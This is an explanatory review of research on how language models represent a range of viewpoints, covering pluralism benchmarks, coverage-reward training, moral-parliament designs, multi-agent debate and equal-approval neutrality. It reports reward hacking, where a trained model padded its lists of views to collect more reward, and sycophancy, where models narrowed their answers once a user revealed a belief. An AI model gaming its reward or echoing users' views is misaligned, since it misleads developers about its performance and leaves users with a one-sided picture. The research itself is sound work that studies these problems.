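The most direct evidence comes from Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions on politics, religion, family, work and other matters of value, and each person answered three. Participants wrote their own view, voted on statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented their view.

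A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented"). This method uses people's votes to define the range of views, so the researchers don't have to draw up a list.

On gun control, for example, the program found six viewpoints. A response that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% in a group with a mixed position would cover two of the six, for a score of 0.33. The researchers also calculated a score that weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, and the same response would score about 0.66.

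| | Share of viewpoints covered | Share weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Satisfying one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | 0.52 if it is the largest |
| Best response from any model for each viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On a typical question, the models covered more than one viewpoint but well under half of them. On the weighted scores, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical model that always satisfied only the largest group. On this evidence, an answer that touches on several views can leave more people feeling unrepresented than one that states the most popular view well. Poole-Dayan and colleagues caution that ratings may vary more within large groups, which would make the threshold of 4 harder to reach.

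That threshold is also hard for a multi-perspective answer to meet, because someone whose position gets one fair paragraph out of five might reasonably give the answer a 3. The benchmark measures whether people feel represented but doesn't penalize answers for including views that nobody holds, so it tests coverage but not validity.

OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions and last on the other 45 by the weighted measure. Models with higher coverage also tended to seem more politically slanted in an earlier study by other researchers. Poole-Dayan's team suggests a possible trade-off between coverage and apparent neutrality, since a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting minority views. But the correlation was only −0.41 across seven models, which could easily be due to chance.

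#### Can an AI model do the rating?

Surveys on this scale are slow and expensive, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores based on human ratings and those based on Gemini's predictions, where 1 means the same order. This figure is misleadingly high because they replaced one model's human ratings at a time, so the other seven models in each comparison kept theirs. Comparing all eight of Gemini's published scores with the eight human scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had the second-lowest score from people and the highest from Gemini.

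Automated scores are therefore weak evidence about which model represents people best, but the results for newer models rely on them. In a 2026 test that used an adapted version of the benchmark and a smaller Gemini model as the rater, GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 even when asked for several perspectives. This score suggests that coverage remains incomplete, but it is not directly comparable with the human scores.

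#### What happens when the user has an opinion

A model's coverage can also change during a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real online discussions into claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer claims once the user had revealed a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that this undermines pluralism where it matters, because a model that agrees with everyone may look diverse across all its responses while each user hears only their own view.

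### Three ways to build such answers

#### Merging models of different communities

Modular Pluralism, a system that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs a main language model with a set of smaller ones. Developers train each small model on text from a different political or cultural community (*Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, 2026). If a user asked about car-free streets, each community model would write a comment, and another model would merge the comments into one answer.

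A developer can inspect each model's comments before they are merged, which is an advantage over a single model. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that no way of combining the comments can add the views of a community that has no model. Readers may also not benefit from the separate comments. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* warns that a poorly designed interface can make varied output read like a single voice.

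#### Rewarding coverage in training

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained single small models to cover many views without being asked. The model lists its perspectives and then writes a summary. A program compares the list with a set of reference views for the same situation, matching each reference view with at most one item, so the model can't earn credit twice for one idea. The reward has three parts:

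1. Up to 1.5 points for the share of reference views that the list covers.
2. Up to 0.3 points for the share of listed views that differ from one another.
3. Up to 0.2 points for following the format.

The table compares the results on the team's own test with those on the adapted version of Poole-Dayan's benchmark. On the team's test, a separate program estimated the probability that a response expressed the reference views.

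| System | Team's own test (out of 100) | Adapted benchmark (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly improved the small model on both tests, but its lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared on the second. This suggests that part of the lead came from learning what the team's own reference views were like. An AI model wrote those views and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the views may favour the values of majority groups.

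The team also observed a form of reward hacking. When they removed the reward for distinct views, responses kept getting longer as the model padded its list to get more matches. Restoring the reward stabilised response length and hardly affected coverage. But making it as large as the coverage reward lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference views.

The reward still does little to protect validity. A list of eight views that covers four of five reference views gets the same reward as a list of those four alone, even if nobody holds the extra four, as long as all eight are distinct.

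#### A parliament of moral theories

The Automated Moral Parliament, which Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum, has delegates that represent moral theories instead of communities. The three theories are deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on overall well-being; and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do. The idea comes from Newberry and Ord's work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right.

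The delegates are meant to debate an answer and vote on it. In the detailed design, this works as follows:

1. Each delegate writes an answer.
2. The other delegates edit it in turn, trying to bring it closer to their own theory while keeping it acceptable to the rest.
3. Every delegate scores each finished answer from 0 to 1.
4. The system adds up the scores, giving more weight to theories its designers find more credible, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

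Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They showed three chatbots 40 answers to moral questions, with scores that people had chosen for each theory, and asked the chatbots to score 20 more. Their total squared error was 35 to 72% lower than when the same chatbots gave each answer a single score for all three theories.

This comparison favored the chatbots that gave a separate score for each theory. On whether it is permissible to take prisoners' organs to save lives, people scored the answer "no" at 0.9 for deontology, 0 for utilitarianism and 0.7 for virtue ethics. No single number can be close to all three. The chatbots that gave single scores also had no examples to learn from. The test shows that chatbots can roughly imitate how people apply each theory, but the editing, debating and voting remain a proposal.

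Even if the parliament worked, it would serve a different purpose from a multi-perspective answer, because it would give the user one compromise. Ouwerx and colleagues also warn that its choices could be inconsistent. It might choose plan A over plan B and B over C, but C over A.

### Debates about culture and blame

Two experiments have had models debate norms and morals. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The task was to judge whether a character's behaviour followed the local norm, broke it, or did neither. Two small models answered, commented on each other's answers and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, chose the final answer.

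Across 21 pairings of seven small models, debate averaged 76.3% accuracy, compared with about 67% for the small models alone. But the larger model that judged the debates scored 79.2% on its own, and only two pairings beat that, by half a point. Some of debate's gain therefore came from adding a stronger model. The exchange itself also helped, since the debaters' own average accuracy rose to 69.1% in one position and 74.2% in the other.

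Ki and colleagues also tested whether debate made accuracy more equal across cultures. They divided the accuracy for each cultural group by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, where the models did best. The average ratio was 0.960 for single models, 0.972 for debate and 0.964 for the larger model alone. Debate therefore made accuracy slightly more equal, but it was already close to equal by this measure.

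That near-equality was due in large part to the instructions, which included the relevant norm. Without it, the small models were right only about 49% of the time, and the gaps between cultures were wider. The models mainly had to apply a stated rule to a story. Each story had only one correct label, so the experiment could not test whether models represent disagreement within a country.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used the 1,000 dilemmas that had most divided readers of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated for up to four rounds about who was to blame.

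When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 revised only 0.6% of its verdicts against Gemini and 3.1% against Claude, while Claude and Gemini revised between 28 and 41% of theirs. When models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became one of the two most conforming models, and its verdicts depended heavily on which model had answered before it. A developer could therefore change the moral judgment on a dilemma just by changing the order in which the same models answer.

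A consensus may also come more from one model rarely changing its verdict than from the models' views converging. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed but later agreed on about 290 dilemmas. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates with Gemini, so all but six at most of those agreements adopted its original verdict. GPT-4.1 was also more lenient. Its first verdict cleared the person who asked in roughly 80% of cases, compared with about half for Gemini. A user who saw only the final verdict would not know that the forum's readers had been deeply divided on these dilemmas.

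### Answers that both sides approve

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes "maximum equal approval" as a way to judge political answers without deciding which side is right (Slachmuijlder, 2025, *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*). Under this rule, an answer is neutral if it represents each side fairly and the same percentage of people on each side approve of it, with that percentage as high as possible.

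Suppose 80% of one side and 30% of the other approve of the first draft of an answer. A second draft gets 60% approval from each side, and a vague third draft gets 25% from each. If approval must be equal across the sides and as high as possible, the second draft is the best of the three.

Stray argues that a neutral model should aim for fair treatment rather than no influence. In Stray's view, good facts and arguments should persuade people, and a model that never influenced anyone would have to withhold good arguments or even lie to stop people from changing their minds. Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy similarly asks editors to represent the main positions fairly.

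Stray illustrates the idea with three answers to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. One takes a firm position, another says only that the issue is complex, and the third, which Stray prefers, sets out the arguments on both sides. People on both sides would plausibly accept the third answer, but only a survey of them could confirm this.

An answer can also win equal approval without covering every viewpoint. The gun control question had six, and an answer that pleased the two main camps equally might omit several of the others. Measuring approval as well as coverage is still useful, because approval tests whether people accept how an answer describes their position as well as whether the answer mentions it.

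### Objections and replies

#### False balance

Setting out both sides is misleading when the evidence has settled the matter. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones, which partly guards against this. They also suggest stating how strongly each view is supported, though they note that language models struggle to do this.

Under this distinction, wide agreement is enough to make an answer reasonable, so a popular falsehood could qualify. Equal approval has a more serious version of the same weakness. If many people on one side believe that hydroxychloroquine reliably helps COVID-19 patients, an accurate answer will lose their approval, and a developer maximising equal approval has a reason to soften it.

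The best reply is to separate facts from values before counting views. Evidence should determine whether car-free streets reduce pollution, while residents should decide how much cleaner air counts against longer journeys. An answer could state the evidence once, with its uncertainty, and present several perspectives only on the trade-off. Equal approval would then be a way to choose among accurate answers. Deciding what counts as settled will sometimes be controversial, but treating everything as open is also such a decision.

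#### Who chooses the views?

Someone has to decide which positions are legitimate and which are fringe. Stray acknowledges this risk and adds that organised groups could manipulate approval ratings and that people with better access to developers could gain too much influence. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that models turn out differently depending on who rates their responses and how developers combine conflicting ratings.

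If an answer gives every view equal space, splitting one position into two gives its supporters twice as much. Poole-Dayan's method leaves designers less discretion over these divisions because it uses participants' votes to form the groups. But it represents only English speakers in the United States, and views with very few supporters may not form a group of their own. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study that measured Overton pluralism separately for particular countries or social groups. Developers have to choose which population to represent, but they can say which one they chose and publish how they collected its views.

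#### Invented disagreement

A model trained or told to find several perspectives may produce them even where people largely agree, or attribute positions to groups based on stereotypes. Fu's reward permits this, and the benchmark scores would not reveal it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that different groups answer similarly, to check that a model preserves agreement as well as disagreement. Measuring validity alongside coverage would help for the same reason. Both checks require evidence from real people, since another model may have the same stereotypes.

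#### Evasion

An answer that sets out several value perspectives may not be enough for people who have to make a decision, such as a city council that eventually has to vote or a person asking whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. More perspectives also don't necessarily lead to better decisions, as Recchia's team found when they showed people opposing arguments on factual questions.

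After setting out several views, a model can explain what each option favours, ask the user which considerations matter most to them, and recommend one on that basis. This combines Overton pluralism with steerable pluralism and makes clear which value the recommendation depends on. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how to act on it.

It is hard to know when to set out several perspectives and when to narrow the answer to fit the user's own values. Narrowing is appropriate when a user asks for advice that respects a religious commitment. But if the user only mentions the commitment while asking what other people think, leaving out opposing views is the failure reported in the study of online discussions.
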